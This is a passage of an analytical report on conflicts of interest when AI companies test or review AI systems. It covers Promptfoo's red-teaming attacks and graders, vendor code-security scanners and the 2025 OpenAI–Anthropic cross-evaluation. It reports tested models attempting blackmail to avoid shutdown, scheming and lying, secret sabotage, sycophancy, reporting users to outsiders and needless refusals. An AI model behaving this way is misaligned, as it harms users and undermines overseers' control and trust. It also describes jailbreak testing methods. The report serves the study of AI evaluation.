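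Promptfoo's hidden attacks predate its purchase by OpenAI. *Configuring Inference*, a Promptfoo guide from before the purchase, said that some attacks needed the company's servers, so the hidden attacks are not evidence that OpenAI closed anything. However, the servers now belong to OpenAI, whose models they test.

That also raises the question about data that CISPE asked about Wiz. When Promptfoo's servers grade a test, they receive the attack and the application's answer. If the application runs on Claude, OpenAI's subsidiary receives an example of an attack that succeeded or failed against Claude. These examples would be useful to a competitor, although OpenAI's privacy terms may limit how it can use them. A user can avoid the servers for some tests by supplying a key, a password that charges the work to the user's own account with a model company. But the guide recommends an OpenAI key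 as the simplest option, and that key sends the data to OpenAI. A bank that wants to keep its tests away from OpenAI has to choose another company's model and give up the attacks that run only on Promptfoo's servers, or pay for a version of Promptfoo that runs entirely on its own machines.

### The choice of grading model

By default, an OpenAI model, GPT-5, decides whether an application passed an attack, according to Promptfoo's *About the Grader*. GPT-5 also writes the attacks by default. Promptfoo says it prefers OpenAI for this because other companies, such as Anthropic, may close the account of a user who asks their models to write harmful messages. This may well be true, and Promptfoo preferred OpenAI before the purchase, but OpenAI's model still both writes and grades the tests by default.

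Promptfoo also runs ordinary tests, such as whether an answer is clear and accurate. For these, the default grader depends on which company's API key the user has supplied. Promptfoo's *LLM Rubric* lists GPT-5 for an OpenAI key, Claude Sonnet 5 for an Anthropic key and Gemini 2.5 Pro for a Google key. This treats the companies equally, but a customer who uses only one company's models will usually have that company's model grade its own work. Models may favour their own output, and they may also miss the same faults when grading as when answering. The first example in Promptfoo's guide to using AI models as judges has one OpenAI model grade another.

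Outsiders can check the grader more thoroughly than they can check the attacks. They can see which model graded a test, read its complete instructions and its reasons for each result, and choose a different model. Suppose GPT-5 passes 92 of 100 answers from an OpenAI-based assistant and 86 of 100 from a Claude-based one. The bank could have a Claude model and a Gemini model grade the same 200 answers. If all three put the OpenAI-based assistant ahead by about six answers, the difference is probably real. If the Claude model puts the Claude-based assistant ahead, a person should read the answers on which the graders disagree, which might take an afternoon.

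This check is weaker when Promptfoo's servers do the grading, because the user has to trust that the servers run the model and instructions Promptfoo describes.

Customers can also influence the grading. Promptfoo lets users add their own guidance, which takes precedence over the standard criteria where the two conflict. This is useful for a bank whose assistant is allowed to name investment funds, because the standard test might treat every mention of a fund as financial advice. But a product manager who needs a clean report could also write guidance that counts the worst failures as passes. Anyone who relies on a Promptfoo report should therefore ask for the settings as well.

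### The order of fixes

A customer with 60 failures will fix some before others and may never fix them all. Promptfoo sorts failures by severity, from low to critical, and uses these levels in its summaries and risk scores. Each type of attack has a default level, listed in the public code.

Promptfoo assigns these severity levels to types of attack, not to companies, so OpenAI could not simply mark Claude's failures as worse. But it could favor its own models in a less obvious way. If they were unusually prone to inventing facts, for example, OpenAI could lower the default severity for invented facts from high to medium. That would move the weakness down the list in every report that uses the default, including those of OpenAI's own customers. However, anyone could find the change and its date in the code's history, and customers can set their own levels.

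The suggested repairs give OpenAI more opportunity to cross-sell. Since October 2025, Promptfoo's reports have recommended changes to an application's instructions and filters to block bad answers, according to Promptfoo's *Release Notes*. OpenAI could use those recommendations to promote its own products, much as Microsoft's Compliance Manager steers customers to Microsoft's labelling tool. Customers could detect this without reading any code by running the same test every few months and checking whether more of the advice led to an OpenAI product.

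Promptfoo also has a little power to set standards, because it decides which attacks count as testing the requirements in outside frameworks. It offers ready-made sets of attacks for some frameworks, such as NIST's risk management framework, and can organise its reports around others, including the EU's AI Act. A company that passes the NIST set may tell its board that it has dealt with the framework, when it has only passed Promptfoo's interpretation of it. However, users can see which attacks are in each set and add others.

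### Support for rivals' models

OpenAI could also let Promptfoo's support for other companies' models fall behind. If Promptfoo took three months to work properly with each new version of Claude, businesses that wanted to test their applications thoroughly would have a reason to build on OpenAI's models instead.

Before the deal, Promptfoo supported many products that it could later stop supporting. Its release notes from the preceding months list new models and tools from Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Meta and xAI, as well as OpenAI. For example, its November 24, 2025 release added Claude Opus 4.5 for customers who used it through Anthropic, Google or Amazon (Promptfoo, 2025).

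The public record since the deal shows no clear neglect of the buyer's competitors. Cankurt's summary of Promptfoo's releases lists support for Claude Opus 4.7 in version 0.121.6, support for GPT-5.5 in 0.121.9, and updates for Anthropic's agent software and Amazon's model service in 0.121.10. The examples in Promptfoo's documentation now include GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.

Some of Promptfoo's conveniences favour OpenAI. A user who has signed in to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, with a ChatGPT account can have Promptfoo write attacks and grade answers without a separate key. The list of default graders has no equivalent for Claude subscribers. Promptfoo also uses Codex by default for tests in which the grader has to open files and use tools, although it accepts Anthropic's agent instead. Users can still test Claude, but OpenAI's products are the easiest way to do the testing, and each grading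 request sent to OpenAI uses a service that OpenAI sells.

A better measure of neglect would be the delay between each new model's launch and the Promptfoo release that supports it. Anyone could use the public release notes to compare this delay for OpenAI and its rivals, before and after March 2026. A model's name in the notes would not establish full support, because Promptfoo could accept Claude's answers while still lacking tests for Claude's newest features. Counting the unfixed bugs that users have reported for each company's models would help detect such omissions.

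### What the open licence protects

Promptfoo's public code has an MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell it. If OpenAI slanted the tests or dropped support for Claude, Anthropic or a group of customers could copy the last good version and develop it separately, which is called forking. OpenAI could release future versions on stricter terms, but it cannot take back the versions people already have. A successful fork would also take away the users OpenAI paid for, so the possibility of one gives OpenAI a reason to keep the tests fair and keep supporting Claude.

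This is a stronger defence than Google can offer for Wiz. If Wiz became unfair, its customers could move to a competitor, but they couldn't keep using a version of Wiz that was still fair.

But the licence doesn't cover everything that makes Promptfoo useful. It doesn't include the software on Promptfoo's servers, which writes the harmful-content attacks and runs the composite and meta strategies, or the AI models that write and grade the tests, which users have to get from OpenAI or someone else. It also doesn't cover the paid business edition or OpenAI's versions inside Frontier, which are separate products. A fork would start with the framework, the attacks that run locally and the grading instructions in the public code, but it would lack some of the best attacks.

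A fork could replace the missing part. A 2025 copy of the code on the code-hosting site DagsHub contains a setting that sends requests for attacks to a different server. A group with enough money could build that server, fill it with its own attacks and leave most of the tool unchanged. It would then have to keep updating the attacks, because those that worked on last year's models often fail on this year's. Promptfoo had 23 employees when OpenAI bought it, and investors had put $18.4 million into it in 2025 alone. Hundreds of volunteers have contributed code, but the people who know the hidden part best now work for OpenAI.

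In November 2026, Cankurt still described the future of the open-source project as unclear. Promptfoo remains open source under the same licence, according to the project's page, so the legal position is fairly clear. It is much harder to predict how much work OpenAI will put into the free version once it can sell a better one inside Frontier.

### Testing close to the model

OpenAI's other defence is that a tester inside the company may find more. Webster and D'Angelo wrote that joining OpenAI would give them access to research on the models and the systems that run them. Someone using an outside tool can see only what goes into a model and what comes out. A team at OpenAI could learn which attacks had worked on a new model during training and add them to Promptfoo before customers used the model. It could also ask the people who train the model to fix a weakness, while an outsider could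 only recommend a filter.

This is an advantage for a company that has already decided to use OpenAI's models. A bank whose assistant runs on GPT would probably prefer testers who know GPT's weaknesses, even if they have some reason to be lenient. It can also have someone else test the assistant.

The same advantage makes comparisons between companies less reliable. If Promptfoo learned much more about GPT's weaknesses than about Claude's, an honest test might find more faults in GPT and make its owner's model look worse. OpenAI could then be tempted to keep the best attacks for Frontier, where customers would use them to repair their agents, and out of the free version that people use to compare models. The licence would allow this, because it does not oblige OpenAI to publish new attacks. A customer choosing between GPT and Claude would do better to use at least one testing tool that neither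 OpenAI nor Anthropic owns.

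## Code security review sold by the makers of coding models

Promptfoo tests how an AI application answers its users. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell tools that look for security flaws in ordinary software. Their models write software too, so a bank can have Claude write its payment system, pay Anthropic to look for flaws in it, and have Claude fix them.

### What the two companies sell

OpenAI began testing its tool with a few customers in 2025 under the name Aardvark, renamed it Codex Security in March 2026, and now includes it in Daybreak, a wider range of security products. OpenAI's *Frontier intelligence for cybersecurity* calls the version that runs on OpenAI's servers Daybreak Defense Factory and the version inside the coding tool Codex the Daybreak Plugin. Anthropic's equivalent is Claude Security, previously called Claude Code Security. Anthropic opened it to all Enterprise customers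 in April 2026, according to the company's *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026).

Both tools first read the customer's code and write a threat model, a description of what the software does and where an attacker might get in. They then look for possible flaws, check each one, rank the results by severity and propose repairs. When it can, Codex Security tests suspected flaws in an isolated environment, according to OpenAI's *Codex Security*. Anthropic's *Use Claude Security* explains that Claude criticises its own findings before the customer sees them. With both tools, people decide which repairs to accept.

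| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Main service | Codex Security, within Daybreak | Claude Security |
| Who can use it | At launch, ChatGPT Pro, Enterprise, Business and Edu customers | Claude Enterprise customers. A plugin that runs on less specialised models is open to all users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool |
| Price | First month free at launch | Pay per use, with up to $25,000 a month in free credits for two months, ending by December 31, 2026 |
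| Vetted access to the models themselves | Daybreak Blue (defence) and Daybreak Red (authorised attacks) | Cyber Verification Program, with three tiers |

Anthropic charges by the token, a piece of text a few characters long that a model reads or writes. Claude Security runs on Claude Mythos 5.2, which starts at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. At those prices, a scan run entirely on Mythos that read 50 million tokens and wrote one million would cost $440. OpenAI's Daybreak page had no price list in spring 2026 and directed buyers to contact sales, according to Forrester's *OpenAI's Daybreak Promises To Improve AppSec But Introduces A New Pricing Model*. A personal blog post, *OpenAI Open-Sourced Its Security Scanner*, relays a complaint from a user who spent more than $100 despite setting a spending limit. Such complaints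 are weak evidence of typical costs but a good reason to try the tool on a small project first.

Claude Security also helps Anthropic sell its coding tool. Anthropic's *Claude enterprise solutions* lists the Enterprise plan at $20 per person per month, with a minimum of 20 people and a one-year commitment. That comes to at least $4,800 a year before usage charges. The plan includes Claude Code, so a company that writes its software with Codex has to buy a competing coding tool to have Claude Security check its code.

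Customers also depend on the supplier to keep their security records. Anthropic retired the first version of Claude Security on November 23, 2026, and customers could not open it or export anything from it after that date. Anthropic had moved most projects and their findings to the new version, but not the scan history, the dates flaws were first found, or the names of the people who had dismissed them. A bank that may have to show a regulator who dismissed a flaw, and when, should keep its own copy of these records.

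### Who earns at each step

The maker of a coding model can charge for finding the flaws its model introduced, much as Microsoft charged extra for the logs that exposed a breach of its own email service. If the bank's programmers use Claude Code, Anthropic earns money when Claude writes the code, when Claude Security scans it, when a programmer opens Claude Code to repair a flaw, and when Claude checks the repair.

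Sometimes the same model both writes and reviews the code. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 for general use and Mythos 5.2 to vetted customers, but both are the same underlying model with different safeguards. If the bank writes its code with Fable and scans it with Claude Security, the model reviews its own work. The bank cannot choose a rival's model for that scan, whereas Promptfoo lets users choose which model grades their tests.

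These payments give Anthropic mixed incentives. Each flaw that Claude Security reports leads to more paid work, so Anthropic benefits from reporting many. But Anthropic could lose the bank's coding business if a report attributed most of the flaws to Claude. A scanner that reports many flaws without identifying their source is compatible with both incentives. A Claude Security finding gives the flaw's location, severity, likely attack and suggested repair, but has no field for the tool or person that wrote the faulty line.

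The omission is probably innocent, since the customer mainly wants the flaw repaired. The bank could supply the missing information by matching the line numbers in each finding with its own record of code changes. If it also recorded which tool wrote each change, it would know after a few months whether Claude, Codex or its own staff produced the most flaws per thousand lines.

The main argument for buying everything from one company is speed. Anthropic reports that several early customers went from a scan to a finished repair in one sitting, work that had previously taken days of discussion between security staff and programmers. A flaw is dangerous until it is repaired, so a slightly biased reviewer that gets flaws repaired today may be better than a neutral one whose report nobody acts on for a month.

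### Whether models go easy on their own work

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had language models score news summaries written by themselves, by other models and by people. The models tended to score their own summaries higher even when human readers thought the summaries equally good. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, recognised its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing better, the models' preference for it increased correspondingly.

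These are old models, and a summary has no single right answer. A model may also be right to prefer its own work, if that work is better. To separate bias from good judgement, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested seven families of models on mathematics, factual and programming questions with known answers. The stronger models preferred their own answers more often, mostly because those answers were right. But when a stronger model was wrong, it was more likely than a weaker one to prefer its own answer. Having the model reason at length before judging reduced this bias.

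The result for wrong answers is more relevant to security, because a security flaw is a mistake by whoever wrote the code. However, both studies had models judge finished answers, while a security scanner searches a large body of code for flaws and usually has no information about who wrote it. The studies therefore give reason to suspect that a scanner will miss more flaws in code written by its own model, but they do not show how many more.

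Anthropic and OpenAI could test whether their scanners miss more flaws in code written by their own models. They could collect programs by Claude, GPT and human programmers that contain similar known flaws, run both companies' scanners on all of them, and compare what each scanner missed. The flaws would have to be unpublished, or a scanner might detect them only because they were in its training data.

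Codex Security tries out suspected flaws, which solves part of the problem. If a suspected flaw lets an outsider into a test copy of the software, the flaw is real no matter which model suspected it. This testing protects customers against false alarms but not against missed flaws, because the tool only tries out flaws that the model suspected.

### A second reviewer from another company

The bank could have Claude write its software and an OpenAI model check it. How much this helps depends on whether the two models miss different flaws.

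*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models on two public sets of test questions and a task screening job applicants. On one question set, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked at random among three wrong options. Models from the same company or with the same design shared more mistakes. But the larger and more accurate models, which a bank would want as reviewers, also shared many mistakes with each other, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

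The 60% figure measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It does not measure how often both are wrong, so it cannot be used as the correlation in Ghanem and Al-Bander's formula. The study also did not test whether models find security flaws, but it is still good evidence against assuming that a different company's model is an independent reviewer.

A second reviewer is less useful if it shares the first one's blind spots. In an invented example, Claude writes a program for a bank, and Claude Security finds 60 of the program's 100 flaws. If OpenAI's scanner then finds 80% of the remaining 40, only 8 are left. But if 20 of those 40 are a kind no current model notices, and OpenAI's scanner finds 80% of the other 20, 24 are left. A third AI scanner could find at most 4 of these, so the bank would do better to pay a human tester.

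As a rival, OpenAI also has a reason to be harsh about Claude's code. Harshness does less damage than leniency in code review, because the bank's programmers can try to reproduce each flaw OpenAI reports and reject any that are not real. They cannot check in the same way for flaws a lenient reviewer left out.

Anthropic's terms limit second opinions on software that a company buys from a supplier. A customer may use Claude Security only on code that it owns and has the right to scan, which generally excludes a supplier's code. A hospital that wants to check a booking system before buying it would have to ask the supplier to run the scan, and the supplier would control which results the hospital saw. The rule also makes it harder for criminals to search other people's software for weaknesses to exploit.

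### What the reviewers have found and fixed

The most public test began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic launched Project Glasswing. It had built a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it considered too dangerous for general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 partners that would use the model to secure their own software and other important systems:

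- the cloud and AI companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft
- the technology companies Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA
- the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks
- the bank JPMorganChase
- the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software

More than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Once these ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written.

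By May 22, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, according to the first update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with the weaker Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview, which rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical severity. Six outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, examined 1,752 of these. They confirmed that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were both real and high or critical. So about 28% were real flaws that the model had overrated. A company that charges for repairs can profit from overrating flaws, although a cautious reviewer would overrate them too. The high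 share of real flaws is strong evidence that the model is useful.

Far fewer of the flaws have been fixed. By May, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic expected many more patches to follow, since maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck counted only 202 fixed findings in Anthropic's public records, or 0.8% of the total. That percentage understates the progress on repairs, because about 90% of the findings had not yet reached a maintainer. Of the roughly 2,300 that had been reported and not withdrawn or marked as duplicates, about 9% had been fixed.

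OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports larger numbers. By June 2026, Codex Security had scanned more than 30,000 codebases, and people had marked over 70,000 of its findings as fixed. An automatic process judged that at least 500,000 more were fixed. OpenAI did not say how often that process was wrong, so the 70,000 figure is safer to use.

Results from OpenAI's open-source work are easier to interpret because the maintainers do not work for OpenAI. OpenAI's *Daybreak* reports 858 issues in 41 projects. OpenAI and its partners produced 263 patches for these issues, and maintainers accepted 143, or just over half. Some of the others may still have been waiting for a decision.

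All these figures count flaws that the tools found. A customer could check what a tool misses by running it on an old version of the customer's own software, in which human testers have since found flaws that were never made public.

### Who gets the strongest reviewer

Anthropic had a good security reason to restrict Mythos Preview. Criminals could use such a model to find the same vulnerabilities in a browser that the browser's maker would use it to find. In May 2026 Anthropic said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like this.

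Anthropic later let more customers receive Claude Mythos 5's findings without access to the model itself. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argued that the risk is greatest when users can instruct the model directly, and much lower when they receive only a finished product such as a patch. Claude Security began scanning with Mythos 5 on August 21.

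By then, the original Glasswing partners had had access to a Mythos model for about four and a half months. CrowdStrike, for example, could search its own products for flaws with a tool that a smaller competitor might not have been able to get. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), and by early June Anthropic had expanded access to more than 200 companies and governments.

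Anthropic gave some of its rivals access to the model. Google, Microsoft and Amazon make their own AI models, but they also sell Claude through their clouds, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to help them as well as a security one. OpenAI was not among the named partners. Wiz, which Google owns, builds on both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic listed it as a technology partner in April, and OpenAI included it in a similar programme in June.

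Security companies are in a more awkward position because they may depend on a supplier that also competes with them. Axios' *OpenAI unveils Codex Security to automate code security reviews* (2026) noted that the launch increased OpenAI's competition with established sellers of code-scanning tools. Some of those sellers want to build OpenAI's or Anthropic's models into their own products. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a security company needs separate approval for each product or service that uses the program's special access to serve customers. Anthropic does not yet approve products that let customers instruct the model directly. It can also withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

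These rules have a security purpose, but they also give Anthropic some control over products that compete with Claude Security. A slow approval could hurt a small company almost as much as a refusal. Anthropic limits its discretion somewhat by publishing what applicants must show, such as professional certifications or a record of reporting flaws. It aims to decide on lowest-tier applications in two days and middle-tier applications in two weeks, although high demand has slowed the middle tier. Outsiders could check for favouritism if Anthropic also published how many applicants it refused and how long each applicant waited, with separate figures for competitors.

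OpenAI has argued that defensive tools "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few". In September 2026 it committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, with priority for organisations such as water utilities, local governments and small banks. About 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were already using Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). Access is much wider than it was under Glasswing at first, but OpenAI still decides who gets its specialised security models. The subsidy may also bring in customers, because OpenAI wants recipients to use it within six months and some will probably pay to continue.

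Access also depends on the US government. It helps Anthropic review every application for the top tier of the Cyber Verification Program, which covers attacks on systems such as power grids. Export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time in 2026, until the government let Anthropic restore it to a set of US organisations. A company that relied only on Mythos 5 for security review would have lost that review through no fault of its own.

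When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for such work. If that body also decided who got access, a security company would no longer need a competitor's permission to use the strongest models. But in October 2026, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into the top tier of its own program.

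## OpenAI and Anthropic testing each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models, and both published their reports on August 27, 2025. A developer that sells safety review may be swayed by the fee, by loyalty to its own products or by dislike of a competitor, and an outsider can rarely tell which. Neither company charged for these tests, so they offer a rare chance to study the effects of rivalry separately from those of payment.

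### What each company tested

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared their results with those of its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic tested the same four OpenAI models and compared them with Claude. All six models were already on sale, and OpenAI reached Claude through the public API. Each company also relaxed some of the filters on its own models that would have blocked the test questions.

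The scores are now out of date. OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 when the reports came out, and has since released GPT-6, while Anthropic has released Claude Fable 5.2. But the reports are still useful evidence of how a company treats a rival's product.

OpenAI used its own in-house tests, with few changes:

- Instructions: a business that builds an application gives the model standing orders, such as keeping a password secret, and a simulated user tries to make the model break them.
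- Jailbreaks: the tester disguises a forbidden request. OpenAI took 60 such requests and tried about 20 disguises on each. In a separate test, a student tried to talk a maths tutor into giving away the answers.
- Facts: the model answers questions from memory, without searching the web, and may decline if it is unsure.
- Scheming: the model gets a chance to misbehave and then lie about it. In one of the 13 scenarios, it has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then finds that the tool would give a much better result.

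Anthropic mostly watched how models behaved in long, invented situations. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of Anthropic's report, an AI agent investigated each model 50 times, for about 100 turns each time. Agents built on Claude also generated thousands of simulated conversations. Anthropic's researchers wrote other scenarios by hand, including some in which the model could resort to blackmail.

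### Whose models did better

If rivalry had bent the findings, each company's models should have done suspiciously well in its own tests.

| Test | Run by | Result | Did it favour the tester? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a secret phrase | OpenAI | Claude level with o3 and o4-mini or slightly ahead | No |
| Obeying the business over the user | OpenAI | Claude slightly ahead of o3 | No |
| Disguised requests | OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini slightly ahead of Claude | Slightly |
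| Maths tutor | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4 best | Mixed |
| Facts from memory | OpenAI | Claude made fewer errors, o3 gave more right answers | Depends on the value of a refusal |
| Scheming | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least | No |
| Helping with misuse | Anthropic | Claude and o3 much more cautious than GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini | Mostly |
| Sycophancy, or agreeing too readily with the user | Anthropic | Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 endorsed delusions most often | No |
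| Reporting the user's organisation to outsiders | Anthropic | Opus 4 did so most, by a small margin | No |
| Blackmail to avoid being shut down | Anthropic | All the models tried it | No |
| Secret sabotage | Anthropic | Claude succeeded more often | No, before an adjustment |
| Needless refusals | Anthropic | o3 refused most, in about 4% of extreme cases | Yes |

The tester's models did better in three of the 12 rows. Anthropic also concluded that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned on most of what it measured than Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's most powerful model in the exercise. "Better aligned" here means that o3 behaved more as its makers and users would want.

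OpenAI's results partly confirm the finding that most favoured Anthropic. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini gave detailed help with drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks, often after little more than a direct request. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were clearly the easiest to fool. The companies' results differed on o4-mini, which resisted OpenAI's disguised requests fairly well. Both results may be right, since a model can refuse a disguised request and still comply with a plain one.

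### Adjustments and emphasis

Bias can also enter after a test, when researchers interpret the results. OpenAI's automatic grader gave Claude slightly lower scores than o3 and o4-mini on disguised requests. OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the failures and concluded that most of the gap came from the grader's mistakes. In one case, a landlord asked how to hide discrimination against families, old people and people with disabilities. Opus 4 listed lawful ways to screen tenants and told the landlord to follow the Fair Housing Act, but the grader marked this as a failure. The grader handled blunt refusals better than polite redirections, and its mistakes were more common for Claude.

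A company that wanted to make Claude look bad could have done so without lying, by publishing only the raw scores. A customer who uses one developer's grader to test another developer's model should expect the same problem, and may not have anyone with time to read the responses it marks as failures.

OpenAI made another choice that helped Claude. Its own models accept an extra layer of instructions from an application's developer, but OpenAI left this layer out of the comparison because Claude had no equivalent. With the layer, o3 scored above 0.98 out of 1 on the maths-tutor test.

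In Anthropic's tests, Claude models succeeded more often than OpenAI's at secretly sabotaging a task, which Anthropic attributed mainly to their greater skill at long tasks in general. After adjusting for that skill, it found o4-mini relatively good at sabotage. The adjustment is reasonable for judging whether a model has a special talent for evading supervision. But someone deciding whether to trust a model with a company's files would care more about the unadjusted result, which was worse for Claude.

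The treatment of refusals is harder to judge, because the value of declining depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Claude declined as many as 70% of the questions in OpenAI's factual tests, and OpenAI recommended that Anthropic give this "specific attention". Suppose, with invented figures, that a cautious model answers 30 of 100 questions, a bolder one answers 90, and each gets half its answers right. Each right answer earns one point. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, both models score zero. If it does twice as much harm, the cautious model scores −15 and the bolder one −45. If it does half as much, the cautious model scores 7.5 and the bolder one 22.5.

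In OpenAI's short-question test, o3 and the two Claude models had roughly equal ratios of right to wrong answers, so their ranking depends almost entirely on how heavily mistakes count. OpenAI said it preferred a refusal to a mistake when a model was unsure, and it reported its own models' higher error rates. Still, it stressed the downside of Claude refusing too often, while Anthropic counted o3's needless refusals.

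### Unfair tests without unfair testers

Both companies warned readers against strict comparisons. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to summarise and score the results, although models can favour their own output. In most of its tests, Anthropic also gave OpenAI's models their tasks in a text format that went against OpenAI's advice for its API. This may have held back the reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Some tests relied on "prefill", in which the tester writes the start of the model's answer and the model continues it. OpenAI did not offer outsiders that feature.

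These problems make o3's good results more convincing, because o3 earned them on a rival's equipment.

Some of OpenAI's tests, by contrast, may have favored Claude. Human attackers had found the questions for its test of conflicting instructions by probing OpenAI's models, and OpenAI had developed nearly all its scheming scenarios against its smaller reasoning models. Claude may therefore have faced attacks designed for other models' weaknesses. OpenAI said this was why it had expected Claude to do well on the conflicting instructions. However, a company usually fixes the weaknesses its own tests reveal, which helps its later models on the same tests, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

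### Limits of a single exercise

One round of tests, involving two companies and six models, is enough to reject the idea that a rival will always slant its findings heavily in its own favour, but far too little to detect a modest slant or predict how Google or a smaller company would behave.

Even the larger samples in the reports cover few cases. OpenAI ran 1,300 scheming tests per model, but these were 13 scenarios repeated 100 times each. A model that schemed every time in one scenario and never in the other 12 would average 7.7%, and replacing that scenario could bring its average to zero. The tester chose the scenarios, and that choice can affect a model's average more than the number of runs does.

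Readers also have no neutral score to compare the results with. If o3 scores higher on OpenAI's tests, it may simply be better. To separate bias from quality, OpenAI, Anthropic and an outside laboratory would each have to run the same test on the same models. Readers of the two reports also cannot know whether either company ran a test and left it out.

The stakes were also low, because the models were already public and OpenAI could answer criticism of o3 by pointing to GPT-5. It would be harder for a developer to report honestly if its findings could delay a rival's biggest launch of the year or let it go ahead.

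### What each side could withhold

A developer that tests a rival's model needs the rival's cooperation. The rival decides which versions the tester can use, which filters to relax and which features to provide, and it can close the tester's account.

The companies also had some influence over the reports. OpenAI's report discussed Anthropic's findings on the day both appeared, so OpenAI must have seen at least some of them beforehand. It responded that GPT-5 had already improved on sycophancy, invented facts and resistance to misuse. Seeing findings early lets a company correct errors, and nothing public suggests that either side asked for a finding to be removed. But each held unpublished results about the other, which would have made it easy to agree that both would leave out something embarrassing.

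Still, OpenAI and Anthropic could resist pressure from each other more easily than a small outside evaluator could, because neither depended on the other for income.

The companies' terms of service gave them another way to put pressure on each other. Anthropic forbids customers to use Claude to build a competing product, and OpenAI has a similar rule. In August 2025, the month the reports appeared, news broke that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* attributes this to a dispute over terms of use. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using its coding tools before GPT-5 launched. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems was standard industry practice, and noted that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API.

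When Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access, it made an exception for benchmarking and safety evaluation. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the withdrawal was unrelated to the joint tests, so it doesn't look like punishment for a bad review.

The exception is still less secure than it sounds, because the same work can be used both to test a model's safety and to build a competitor. Suppose OpenAI tests Claude's safety by sending it 1,000 messages from simulated users in distress and recording which replies are dangerous. If OpenAI then trains GPT on the 900 good replies, it is also using Claude to build a competitor. Anthropic would see the same 1,000 messages whether or not OpenAI trained on the replies, so it would have to guess. If it guessed wrong, an honest tester could lose access. A company that disliked a tester's findings could also falsely claim to suspect such training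 as a reason to cut off access.

### The agreement that the companies did not sign

A contract written for testing could settle such questions in advance. The Information reported in September 2026 that the two companies had neared a deal to stress-test each other's AI. According to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese news item relaying that report, the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement earlier in 2026 to run a series of tests for flaws and possible dangers. Each company would get API access to the other's commercial models but not to unreleased ones, and both would promise not to keep the other's data.

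The promise about data would bar OpenAI from saving Claude's answers for training and Anthropic from saving OpenAI's test questions, which pass through its servers, to train Claude to do well on them. Depending on its wording, the promise might also make disputes harder to settle, because a tester that has deleted a model's answers cannot prove that the model gave them.

A bigger weakness is that the exercise excluded unreleased models. Testing a model after release can lead to fixes, but it comes too late to stop a dangerous launch.

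The reason the deal failed is not public. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, relays an account that the companies reached the formal contracting stage and then abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons". Ehsan, who writes for investors, suggests some likely obstacles. A company that reveals where its model breaks suffers the commercial harm at once, while everyone shares the safety benefit. A tester could also use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, a practice called distillation.

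Legal liability may be another obstacle. Suppose OpenAI warns Anthropic in writing that a model gives usable instructions for attacking a water plant, Anthropic keeps selling it, and someone uses those instructions. The warning would be the victims' strongest evidence in a lawsuit. Elon Musk, whose own AI company competes with both, said that liability for ignoring a rival's warning "would be enormous". That risk gives a company good reason to take warnings seriously, but it also gives its lawyers a reason to prefer not to receive any. Ehsan proposes requiring testing of every developer, so that no company takes on the legal risk alone.

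These explanations are plausible, but none has been reported as a cause. The companies had accepted some of the same risks in 2025, when they published criticism of each other's models.

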